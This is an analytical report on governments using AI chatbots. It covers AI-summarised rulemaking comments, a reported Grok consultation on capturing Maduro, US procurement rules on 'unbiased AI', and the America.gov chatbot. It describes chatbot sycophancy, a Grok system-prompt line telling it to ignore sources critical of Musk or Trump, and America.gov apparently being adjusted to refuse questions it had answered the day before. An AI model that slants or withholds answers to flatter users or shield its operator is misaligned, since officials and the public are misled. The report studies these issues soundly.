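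Ascher proposes testing the software on comments from past rules and comparing its summaries with what the agency's staff found at the time. For a new rule, staff could independently choose a sample of comments they consider significant and check whether the summary includes them. A random sample would be worse, because 500 out of 10,000 comments would have only a 5 percent chance of including the letter about parking. But the staff's sample would still miss an important letter that nobody has noticed.

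### When AI writes to AI

People outside government also use chatbots. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, said the department used to get perhaps ten responses when it asked companies for information or proposals. "Now, we're getting 500," he said, because everybody uses a chatbot to write them, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*.

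These companies hoped to sell something to the government, so the figures aren't evidence that comments on proposed rules have risen fiftyfold. A company also has more to gain from a contract than most people do from commenting on a rule. But a chatbot makes both kinds of document easy to write, so comments will probably increase as well.

Agencies have begun using AI to deal with AI-written proposals. The Defense Department told bidders in one competition that it might use AI to summarize their proposals and identify strengths and weaknesses, though officials would make the final choice. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies how it could distinguish real skill from generated text.

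If the same thing happens with regulations, it could create a feedback loop. An agency drafts a rule with a chatbot. Commenters paste the proposal into their own chatbots and ask for a response. The agency's software summarizes the comments, and a chatbot drafts the agency's reply and the final rule. That text then becomes material for the next rule. At each step, a person may read only a summary of what the previous model wrote.

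An agency can still hear from both sides when commenters use sycophantic chatbots, because the same chatbot will attack the rest hours for a haulage firm and defend them for a safety group. The larger danger is that chatbots add pages but no new facts. They can rearrange what is in the proposal and their training data, but they will leave out the truck parking unless the user mentions it.

Suppose that ten people comment on a proposed rule and only one, a haulage firm, describes a parking problem. If 490 AI-generated comments also arrive and none mentions the problem, the share that does falls from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. A summary that leaves out any point made in fewer than 1 percent of comments would have included the problem before the generated comments arrived, but would now omit it. The generated comments may also repeat one another because they come from a few similar models, and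 an official could mistake the repetition for consensus.

Chatbots can also help people comment on proposed rules. A truck driver who has never written to an agency can describe a parking problem in his own words and get a clear letter with the right reference number. The agency should want that letter, so it needs to check comments for new facts rather than discard every one that seems to come from AI.

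No one has shown that any single rule was drafted with AI, drew AI-generated comments and had those comments sorted by AI. The Department of Transportation comes closest. It has planned to draft rules with Gemini, it uses AI to sort comments, and it has reported receiving large volumes of AI-generated text, though only in procurement.

### What a court might object to

Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts could overturn agency actions that involve AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

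That argument alone may not defeat a rule. Judges can't observe an official's thinking either. Goodwin and Salem explain that judges are reluctant to probe what officials were thinking and look at the agency's process instead. If staff checked and agreed with every claim in an AI-generated preamble, the agency can still give real reasons for the rule.

An unanswered comment is a more concrete risk. If the software drops the letter about truck parking and the final rule never addresses it, haulage firms can point to the letter in court. They don't have to explain how the software works or even know that the agency used it. Comments often play a substantial role in lawsuits over regulations, according to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026).

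An agency may not base a rule on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but Goodwin and Salem worry that a model trained on internet forums could introduce racial or sexual stereotypes without anyone noticing. They want agencies to buy AI for such work through a slower, negotiated procedure that would let them demand information about its training. This could help against inherited prejudice, but it would help less with sycophancy, because a court would also need to know what the official typed.

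Skerry thinks Transportation's plan would probably fail in court. She cites Governing for Impact's argument that the act requires some substantive human involvement, so an agency can't hand the whole job to AI. But the presenter left 10 to 20 percent of the work to people, and a judge would have to decide whether that was enough. Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants doesn't settle this, because she didn't decide the claim under the act.

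### Which rules AI has written

There is no public record of a final rule that was clearly drafted with AI. The best-documented candidate is a Federal Aviation Administration rule. According to a Transportation Department employee, the department had drafted it with AI but had not yet published it in January 2026. Goodwin and Salem mention a report that DOGE used SweetREX to write "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but they don't name any of those deregulations. Ascher writes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft the documents, but this doesn't show that the tool has produced a final rule.

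The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025), lawyers said it was hard to find out how and when environmental agencies use AI. Student Defense, a group that works on students' rights, asked the Education Department in July 2025 for records of any AI use in rulemaking, and sued in October after receiving none. Skerry cites the lawsuit when saying that the department appears to have used AI on comments, but in the complaint Student Defense says only that agencies may be doing so and asks for documents that would show it.

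The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is studying how agencies receive, analyze and answer public comments, and the study may eventually reveal more about their use of AI. On October 26, 2026, ACUS asked people who have commented on federal rules how agencies handled their comments. The request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI by name. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the project description from April did name AI and also covered the contractors that agencies use to process comments. ACUS offered consultants at most $25,000 for the work.

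Any recommendations would be nonbinding, though Legal 500 expects agencies to follow them promptly. The consultants will take part in a meeting of the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. At Zerzan's pace of 30 days per draft, one team at the Department of Transportation could send the White House about a dozen proposed rules before December 2027.

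## The president's reported use of Grok, and other leaders who consult chatbots

According to Time magazine, Donald Trump asked Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, about capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few weeks before US forces did so. A president can act on a chatbot's answer about a military operation without showing it to anyone, whereas lawyers, economists and the public review a federal regulation before it takes effect.

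There is no evidence that Grok's answer was the deciding factor in the operation. But Trump was reportedly very impressed with Grok after it answered a question that was easy to get right.

### The meeting in December 2025

*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile that Time published on October 1, reports that Musk came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025 and that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly called Maduro a repressive dictator whom Venezuelans deeply disliked, and predicted that many of them "would likely celebrate his downfall." Goddard (2026) quotes the passage about Grok in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*.

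US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and celebrations followed. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious."

The only known source for Grok's answer is an unnamed official who was in the room, whose account Time published about ten months after the meeting. Time's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). Nobody has published the conversation itself. The official's version is one sentence long, but chatbots often answer such questions in several paragraphs, so Grok may have given warnings that the official forgot or left out.

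Some headlines went further than Time did, such as Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela*. But The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. According to *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro*, a Romanian report by Mediafax based on Euronews, Trump asked how people would react, not whether he should act, and his administration was already preparing for what might follow Maduro's removal. He probably leaned toward the operation before he asked. The answer could still have made him more confident and less interested in objections, though this is a guess.

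### A true answer can also please

Grok's answer was probably correct. Nearly eight million Venezuelans had left their country, and tallies the opposition published after the 2024 election showed Maduro losing by about two to one. A good analyst would have told any president, even one who wanted to leave Maduro alone, that many people would be glad to see Maduro go.

Trump presumably liked the answer, but that doesn't make it sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues proposed a test under which an answer is sycophantic only if the model shifts it toward the user's view and makes it worse by doing so. The reported exchange contains only one version of the question, so it can't show whether Grok shifted its answer toward Trump's view.

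To find out, someone would have to ask again with the opposite leaning, for example, "My advisers want to capture Maduro, and I think they're wrong. How would Venezuelans react?" If Grok still predicted celebrations, with the same caveats, its answer reflected what it had learned about Venezuela. If its answers mentioned armed groups loyal to Maduro and resentment of foreign troops only when the president sounded reluctant, they were slanted to suit what he already thought.

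This test would no longer be reliable on Venezuela with an up-to-date chatbot, because the chatbot's answers could reflect what happened in January. Researchers would need the version of Grok that Trump used, with no access to later news, or a similar question about an operation that hasn't happened.

In early 2025, EJ Montini, a columnist at the Arizona Republic, asked Grok to rate how likely it was that Trump was a "Putin compromised asset," and told it to consider Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative" about Putin. Futurism reports that Grok put the probability at 75 to 85 percent. This counts against the idea that Grok always favors Trump. The loaded wording may also have raised the estimate, but Montini didn't publish a neutral version of the question for comparison, and Trump's case lacks one too.

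### What one success is worth

Trump reportedly admired Grok after its prediction came true. Suppose a president thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good forecaster or a flatterer. To decide how much one correct prediction should raise his opinion of it, he can update those odds in the same way as the official who weighed an adviser's endorsement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good forecaster had a 95 percent chance of being right about the celebrations. A flatterer might have had a 90 percent chance, because what the president wanted to hear also happened to be true. A correct prediction would then multiply the odds that the chatbot is a good forecaster by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, raising the probability from 50 percent to 51.

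A surprising prediction that came true would have been much stronger evidence that the chatbot was a good forecaster. Suppose it had predicted that Maduro's vice president, not the opposition, would end up in charge, and that a good forecaster would get this right 60 percent of the time and a flatterer 10 percent. The same president should then be 86 percent confident that the chatbot is a good forecaster. He would need about 33 independent easy predictions, all correct, to become equally confident.

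The vague wording of Grok's reported answer also made it hard to disprove. "Many" and "likely" would fit a few thousand people in one square as well as crowds across the whole country. Even an empty square might not have refuted the prediction, since people could have stayed home for fear of the police.

It was also hard to judge the size of the celebrations from a phone. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* cites a Euronews report of large celebrations across Venezuela, so the prediction seems to have come true. But AI-generated videos of celebrating Venezuelans spread at the same time. MCAC's *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026) lists Trump and Musk among the public figures who shared misleading images and videos after the capture, and The Daily Beast reports that Musk fell for a fake celebration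 video. People would have made such videos even if few Venezuelans had celebrated, so a leader who relied on the videos would have learned little about whether his chatbot was right.

Trump also asked questions for hours, but the public knows about only one prediction. A chatbot that answered ten yes-or-no questions about the future by coin toss would get at least one right 99.9 percent of the time, and someone who remembered only the correct answers would overrate it. Predictions about operations that a president decides against are never tested, so people wouldn't credit the chatbot for a warning that put him off a bad idea.

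A single failure can mislead an official just as easily. On the morning of the capture, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, probably because the free version was relying on older training data. An official who had tried only that question might have dismissed chatbots altogether, although a model without access to that morning's news can still be useful on the history of Venezuelan politics.

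### The questions that are missing

The reported question also covered only a small part of what a president needed to know. Venezuelans could be delighted to lose Maduro and still object to the bombing that removed him, or to whoever came next. Trump may have raised these issues with Grok or with his staff, but Time's account of the exchange doesn't include them.

The most obvious missing question is who would govern after Maduro fell. Atlanta Black Star (2026) reported that week that his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, had taken over. Another is what Venezuelans would think of American control. Trump announced that US oil companies would enter the country and repair its oil industry, which energy analysts told Fortune (2026) could take years. According to Truthout, which opposed the operation, recent polls in Venezuela show deep dissatisfaction with Trump and with the leadership he installed.

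He would also have needed an estimate of the deaths. Truthout reports that Venezuelan officials counted 100 people killed, including civilians. Somebody should also have asked whether the president could order the attack without Congress. A chatbot could at least have flagged that question as disputed.

A good human adviser might have brought up some of this without being asked. Grok may have too, and the official may have remembered only the part about celebrations. But if Grok answered only the question Trump typed, it gave him a correct fact about Maduro's popularity that he could easily mistake for a forecast that the operation would go well.

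### The letter from Raskin and Garcia

On October 28, 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to ask Trump whether he had sought Grok's advice on his official duties. In the letter, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) released, they told him to preserve every prompt that he, his staff and his advisers had given a chatbot for official purposes, along with the answers. They argue that these are presidential records, which belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978.

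Raskin and Garcia object that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress before he attacked Venezuela. They also argue that a chatbot's designers can manipulate its answers, and that using an unsecured chatbot could expose secrets. Even if Grok's answer was perfect, a question about capturing Maduro, typed a few weeks before the raid, could give anyone with access to the logs a clue to what the president might do. Their letter notes that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, but offers no evidence that anyone leaked the question.

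The two Democrats cite press reports of two military episodes to show that AI makes dangerous mistakes. In the first, from CNN, the US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship that, according to an intelligence report, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. In the second, from Bloomberg, "overreliance" on AI allegedly contributed to a US strike on an Iranian elementary school.

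The letter says the strike killed at least 123 children, while Yeni Şafak's *House Democrats demand Trump preserve AI chatbot records* reports about 175 dead, most of them schoolgirls aged 12 or younger. The two figures may be compatible, since the letter's figure is a minimum and counts only children.

Neither episode establishes a role for Grok, as The Korea Times notes. If the reports are right, the fault is also closer to automation bias, or trusting a wrong answer too much, than to sycophancy. Nothing in the letter suggests that the ship report's author wanted to find nuclear parts or that the chatbot was humoring him.

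Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11. It would cover ten topics by IBTimes UK's count, one of which is Trump's own use of chatbots, including in front of people outside government such as Musk. Raskin and Garcia also want to know whether AI companies can read White House prompts or train models on them, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. The record of the December meeting would show exactly what Trump asked and what Grok warned him about. No one has reported whether he used Musk's phone or account, but if he did, the White House may never have had a copy.

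A White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. That statement offers limited reassurance because the administration doubts that the law requires much. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, according to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, which supports a lawsuit by historians to have the records preserved. White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson told Good Morning America that under the administration's new policy "important records will be preserved." Under that wording, an official could presumably delete the Grok conversation if they considered it unimportant.

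The November deadline passed without any widely reported briefing. Around that date, the White House and Garcia argued about Democratic oversight in general, not Grok. The White House warned that the investigations Democrats were planning might amount to "blatant criminality," and Garcia replied that Trump seemed to have "something to hide," according to KSL's *White House claims 'criminality' in Democratic oversight*.

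*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will be able to issue subpoenas from January 3, 2027. Until then, Raskin and Garcia can request information but not compel it. By January, they may also have more urgent demands. On November 24, they and two colleagues wrote to Trump again, this time about the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

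### The government's own reviews of Grok

Some officials had doubts about Grok long before the letter. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on two government reviews, which The New Republic summarized in *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*. The General Services Administration had added Grok to its catalog for agencies in September 2025, but a report by the agency found that biased data or outside meddling could influence the chatbot too easily. A 2024 review by the National Security Agency found Grok a bigger security risk than Claude.

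Ed Forst, a top GSA official, issued a warning about Grok that reached the White House, and Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, called a senior xAI executive. So the president's staff was worried about the chatbot that had reportedly impressed him.

These findings, as reported, concern manipulation and security, not sycophancy. A model easily swayed by bad data might also be easily swayed by a user's opinion, but testers would have to check that separately. The National Security Agency must have examined a version at least about a year older than the one Trump used. The New Republic, a magazine hostile to the administration, is summarizing a newspaper's account of documents that the public can't read.

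In February 2025, Grok's instructions briefly included one to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Such an instruction could greatly affect the answers given to a president who spends hours asking about his own legacy, though it would hardly matter for a question about Maduro. Nobody has shown that any such instruction was in force in December.

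The Journal reported that agencies were using Grok less and less, except to play the enemy in war games. By October, its position looked stronger. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Agriculture Department is sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level security approval, and that the Treasury, the health department and the government's personnel office use Grok to varying degrees. According to Mediafax, Pentagon officials have said that a government version of Grok supported troop deployment and target selection during the war with Iran, but this doesn't tie Grok to the school.

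### A second opinion in Stockholm, and seven questions in London

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat quite often in his work, mainly for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

Swedish critics attacked him for it. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said that he didn't enter sensitive information. That is a sensible limit, and Trump's question about Maduro would have broken it.

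Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view is better than his critics allowed, because it prompts a chatbot that tends to agree with users to produce objections. But if he first explains his plan and asks for comments, a sycophantic chatbot may just reword his opinion instead of giving him a second one. Nobody has published his prompts, so we have only his own description, and politicians are likely to pick examples of their AI use that sound thoughtful.

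Seven questions that Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT when he was the UK's technology secretary are public because New Scientist obtained them under freedom of information law. He asked it to explain terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion," and asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. He also gave his job title and asked which podcasts would suit him. The title was useful context for that question, because a good podcast for a minister may not suit someone in a different job.

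One reason ChatGPT gave for the slow adoption was a lack of government support, which was probably an unwelcome answer for the minister in charge of AI policy. But one answer to one neutral question is little evidence of how honest ChatGPT is in general, just as the Venezuelan celebrations are little evidence of how good Grok's judgment is. Kyle's department said the chatbot didn't replace the advice he received from officials.

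Kyle's case is much better documented than Trump's, perhaps because it is much less important. A government has little reason to withhold a question about antimatter, but the British government refused when others asked for broader lists of ministers' prompts.

### Did a chatbot write the tariff formula?

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced separate tariffs for dozens of countries. The journalist James Surowiecki worked out that the rates followed a very simple rule:

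tariff = ½ × (US imports from the country − US exports to it) / US imports from the country,

with a minimum of 10 percent. For example, the United States imported $28 billion of goods from Indonesia and had a trade deficit with it of $17.9 billion. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 64 percent, and half of that is Indonesia's tariff of 32 percent. The US trade representative's office published a more impressive formula with two extra factors in the denominator, one for how strongly imports respond to prices and one for how much of a tariff reaches those prices. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so cancel out.

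People on social media then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade, and got much the same rule. Many concluded that a chatbot had written the policy.

Officials may have got the tariff formula from a chatbot, but the match between the formula and chatbots' answers is weak evidence that they did. Anyone who wants a simple tariff aimed at trade deficits will soon think of dividing the deficit by imports, and an official could have done so without help. The people who tested the chatbots also knew which formula they were looking for and could adjust their prompts until it appeared.

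Even if a chatbot supplied the formula, flattery need not have been involved. A request for a tariff that would eliminate a trade deficit assumes that the deficit is the problem and a tariff is the cure, so a chatbot that followed instructions would have given the same rule to a supporter or an opponent of free trade. Showing where the formula came from would require a prompt or a draft dated before April 2.

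## How governments change the answers their AI gives

When the president questioned Grok about Venezuela, its developer had already chosen the chatbot's instructions and training. A government that runs its own chatbot can make some of those decisions itself. In this adjustment loop, officials who later use the chatbot may take its answers as neutral.

A housing ministry that wanted its chatbot to give more favorable answers about rent caps would have six main ways to do it. It could write conditions into the purchase contract, add a line to the system prompt, remove a critical study from the files the chatbot searches, block the topic, switch to another company's model, or put pressure on the company it already uses. Outsiders can detect some of these methods much more easily than others.

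| Means | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Published orders and contract clauses | What suppliers disclose and how agencies judge it |
| System prompt | Different answers, if the public can use the tool | The wording and who changed it |
| Choice of sources | Citations and edited web pages | Internal files and the ranking of results |
| Blocked topics | Refusals | The list of topics and the reason for it |
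| Choice of supplier | Contract announcements | Why officials chose that company |
| Pressure on suppliers | Public threats and bans | Private calls, and changes a company makes to avoid trouble |

A blocked topic is the easiest change to notice because the user gets a refusal, but a changed system prompt may leave no sign. If the minister's successor gets four arguments for a rent cap and one against, she can't tell that the same question would have produced three on each side a year earlier.

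Changing the sources an AI uses is nearly as hard to notice. America.gov, a chatbot that the US government opened to the public in September 2026, gave the Associated Press an answer that attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and cited "federal climate-science pages." An agency that rewrote those pages could change the answer without altering the chatbot, and the new answer would still cite an official source. Outsiders could compare the pages with archived copies, but they can't check an agency's internal files this way.

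The government announces which suppliers it picks but doesn't always explain why. When a federal nutrition website began sending visitors to Grok, the White House and two departments did not tell Government Executive why they had chosen it, whether a government contract covered it or what guardrails applied.

### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles."

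The first principle is truth-seeking. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

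Under that exception, if the housing minister writes that his cap will stop greedy landlords, a supplier could say that the minister's own words prompted the slant in the answer. The neutrality principle therefore does little to prevent political sycophancy. The truth-seeking principle might cover it, since an answer that leaves out the evidence against the cap is hardly objective. But neither principle mentions answers that change with the person asking.

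The words "readily accessible" also make the second principle partly a disclosure rule. The order lets suppliers reveal ideological judgments by sharing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. A company that told its model to favor free trade might satisfy that part of the principle by showing users the instruction, even though the model wouldn't be neutral.

The administration argues that it is making AI neutral. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the order protects Americans from AI outputs that put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order gives three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.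 A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

These are faults whatever one's politics, although two of the three involve images and the order applies to language models. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy. This is a reasonable position for a buyer, and it has some support from audits, which often find that language models lean left-liberal.

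The order names only one dogma, DEI, which weakens the case. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A supplier who heard that would worry much more about a model leaning left than one leaning right.

### What suppliers must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI," which makes the second sound more neutral. The memorandum covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to apply it. It expires after two years unless OMB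 extends it.

An agency must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a "card" that summarizes how the model or system works and what its risks are, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

If its plans for the model call for more detail, an agency can also request the instructions that tell the model how to handle incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous information. It can ask what the filters block, whether a reseller has altered the model, and how the model did in tests for bias.

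Vought suggests tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case for a tax rise, then compare the answers. This can expose a fixed slant, but to find sycophancy, a tester would have to make the same request as different users, which the memorandum doesn't suggest.

Each agency judges compliance for itself, mainly by reading what the supplier sends. The memorandum doesn't set a pass mark or require any particular test. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the supplier to then pay the cost of removing the system.

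Agencies can also ask about changes a supplier made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Vought does not list changes made at the US government's request. He mentions "customizable system instructions," which let an agency add its own directions to the supplier's, but doesn't tell agencies to publish them. A civil servant could therefore learn that a model had been adapted for the European Union without learning that her own department had instructed it to avoid a subject.

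### Lawfare's criticism

Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that the principles are a good aim but their enforcement is weak. Her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belongs to a coalition that has urged the budget office to act against Grok, so she is involved in the dispute she analyzes.

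Her strongest objection is that suppliers largely test their own models. They choose how much detail to put in their cards, and they can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The earlier purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation, but the new one, M-26-04, doesn't mention it. Vought tells agencies to follow both memoranda, which narrows this gap. Agencies can run their own tests, but little in M-26-04 stops them from relying on the supplier's scores instead.

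Hickok also calls the treatment of existing contracts "a massive loophole." Agencies need to revise these contracts only "to the extent practicable," and must do so before using an option to extend them. Grok's 18-month agreement dates from September 2025, so it could have run until March 2027 on its old terms.

Her complaint that reports of bad outputs go only to the supplier is less convincing, because the memorandum also requires agencies to set up a process for their own employees to report violations. But neither the supplier nor the agency has to publish the reports, so two departments might never learn that they have the same problem.

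Hickok also doubts that the truth-seeking principle can work, since a language model has no mechanism for determining what is true. A buyer can still check its answers. For example, an agency can ask 500 questions about tax law, have its lawyers mark the answers and reject a model that gets too many wrong. This would be much harder for questions such as whether a rent cap is good policy, because the lawyers would disagree about which answers were right.

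Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh." Hickok replies that nobody had imposed any. In February 2026, according to FedScoop, more than 30 groups told the budget office that Grok's record was "patently incompatible" with the administration's own requirements, but agencies continued to adopt Grok.

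### The clause that suppliers sign

GSA had to turn these principles into contract language and dropped much of them in the process. It released a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

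GSA issued the final clause on September 28. It replaces the principles with a single duty to use "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause drops the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been.

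The government can still run automated tests on a model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content." It can also suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and drop the supplier. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks the clause's final version leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

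The word "unsolicited" leaves the same gap as the exception in the order, because an official who states his opinion has arguably solicited an answer agreeing with it.

If a chatbot searches documents or works through several steps, the supplier must now make a summary of the recorded steps available to the agency, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The summary, which the public wouldn't see, could show the agency that a briefing on rent caps drew on only one side's studies.

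### Two days of America.gov

On September 29, 2026, the day after GSA issued the clause, Trump launched America.gov. The site is meant to help people find services scattered across many agencies. Its chatbot, which Trump called "damn good," runs on Gemini and Grok.

The chatbot soon gave answers that contradicted Trump, including that official sources did not show widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president a third time. At the launch, Trump claimed to be the first president to forgo his salary, but the chatbot listed George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as having done so before him.

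The government chatbot also answered questions about Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill." When asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other services, it cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. When asked to say in one word whether the law made the poorest Americans poorer and the richest richer on average, it answered "Yes." Both exchanges appear in The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*.

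Within a day, many users got refusals instead. Several received a message that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary," which now included election results and estimates of how legislation would change Medicaid.

News organizations disagree about when this began and how far it went. NDTV and The Straits Times both ran the news agency AFP's account, which The Straits Times titled *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). In the Axios article *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) compared her results with those of colleagues in other places.

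| Report | Tuesday, September 29 | Wednesday, September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Answered about the 2020 election, then refused while Trump was still speaking | Not covered |
| AFP, on NDTV | Answered about election fraud | Refused on election fraud, still contradicted Trump on inflation |
| Lotz | Answered | Refused Lotz at about 9:15 a.m., answered a colleague in Arkansas, answered Lotz again by late afternoon |
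| The New Republic | Answered about fraud, inflation and benefit cuts | Refused on all of these |

All four accounts can be true if the chatbot treated users differently. A reporter who asked about the election early on Tuesday and didn't ask again until Wednesday would have missed the refusals that the Associated Press saw during the launch.

The disagreement over inflation may have a similar explanation. When AFP asked about Trump's claim that the country had the "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden, the chatbot answered that official price data did not support it. Daniel Dale of CNN got a refusal when he asked whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history. The results may have differed because of wording, timing or chance. Lotz's colleagues found that rewording a question about the election could change the response.

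### Whether somebody changed the settings

The White House did not confirm a change, saying only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot told her it could not share its internal instructions. The New Republic's article says only that someone at GSA appears to have adjusted the chatbot, although its headline says Trump reprogrammed it.

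David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations for the inconsistent answers. A question about the 2020 election may be close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions, so it answers on one attempt and refuses on the next. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user could get an old answer while another gets a new one.

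Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The New Republic lists five questions that the chatbot answered at first and refused a day later. Even if the chatbot had been equally likely to answer or refuse each time, all five would turn out that way only about once in 1,024 attempts. But critics had more reason to post questions whose answers had changed, and the five responses were not independent. The most likely cause is a new instruction or filter, perhaps followed by a second adjustment on Wednesday that restored the answers, though only GSA's records could establish this.

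The New Republic describes the refusals as an extreme form of sycophancy. Sycophancy usually means favoring the user, but many of these users wanted to hear that Trump was wrong. If somebody changed the settings to spare the president embarrassment, the new answers favored the chatbot's operator instead. A test that compares users with opposite views could miss this, since both might get the same refusal.

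### The case for declining political questions

A chatbot for government services has good reasons to avoid politics. Passport clerks don't tell applicants what they think of the president's budget, and most applicants probably prefer that. Statements on America.gov also carry the government's authority, so a wrong or slanted one could do more damage than the same words from an ordinary chatbot. And if an administration won't let its chatbot contradict the president, refusing to answer is much better than giving a false answer.

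Some of the questions were also likely to produce contentious answers. One user asked how many children would die because of cuts to foreign aid, and the chatbot cited a projection of 4.5 million additional deaths of children under five by 2030. A cautious operator could reasonably leave that figure out because it comes from a single study. A one-word answer about who gains from a tax and spending law has no room for the assumptions behind it.

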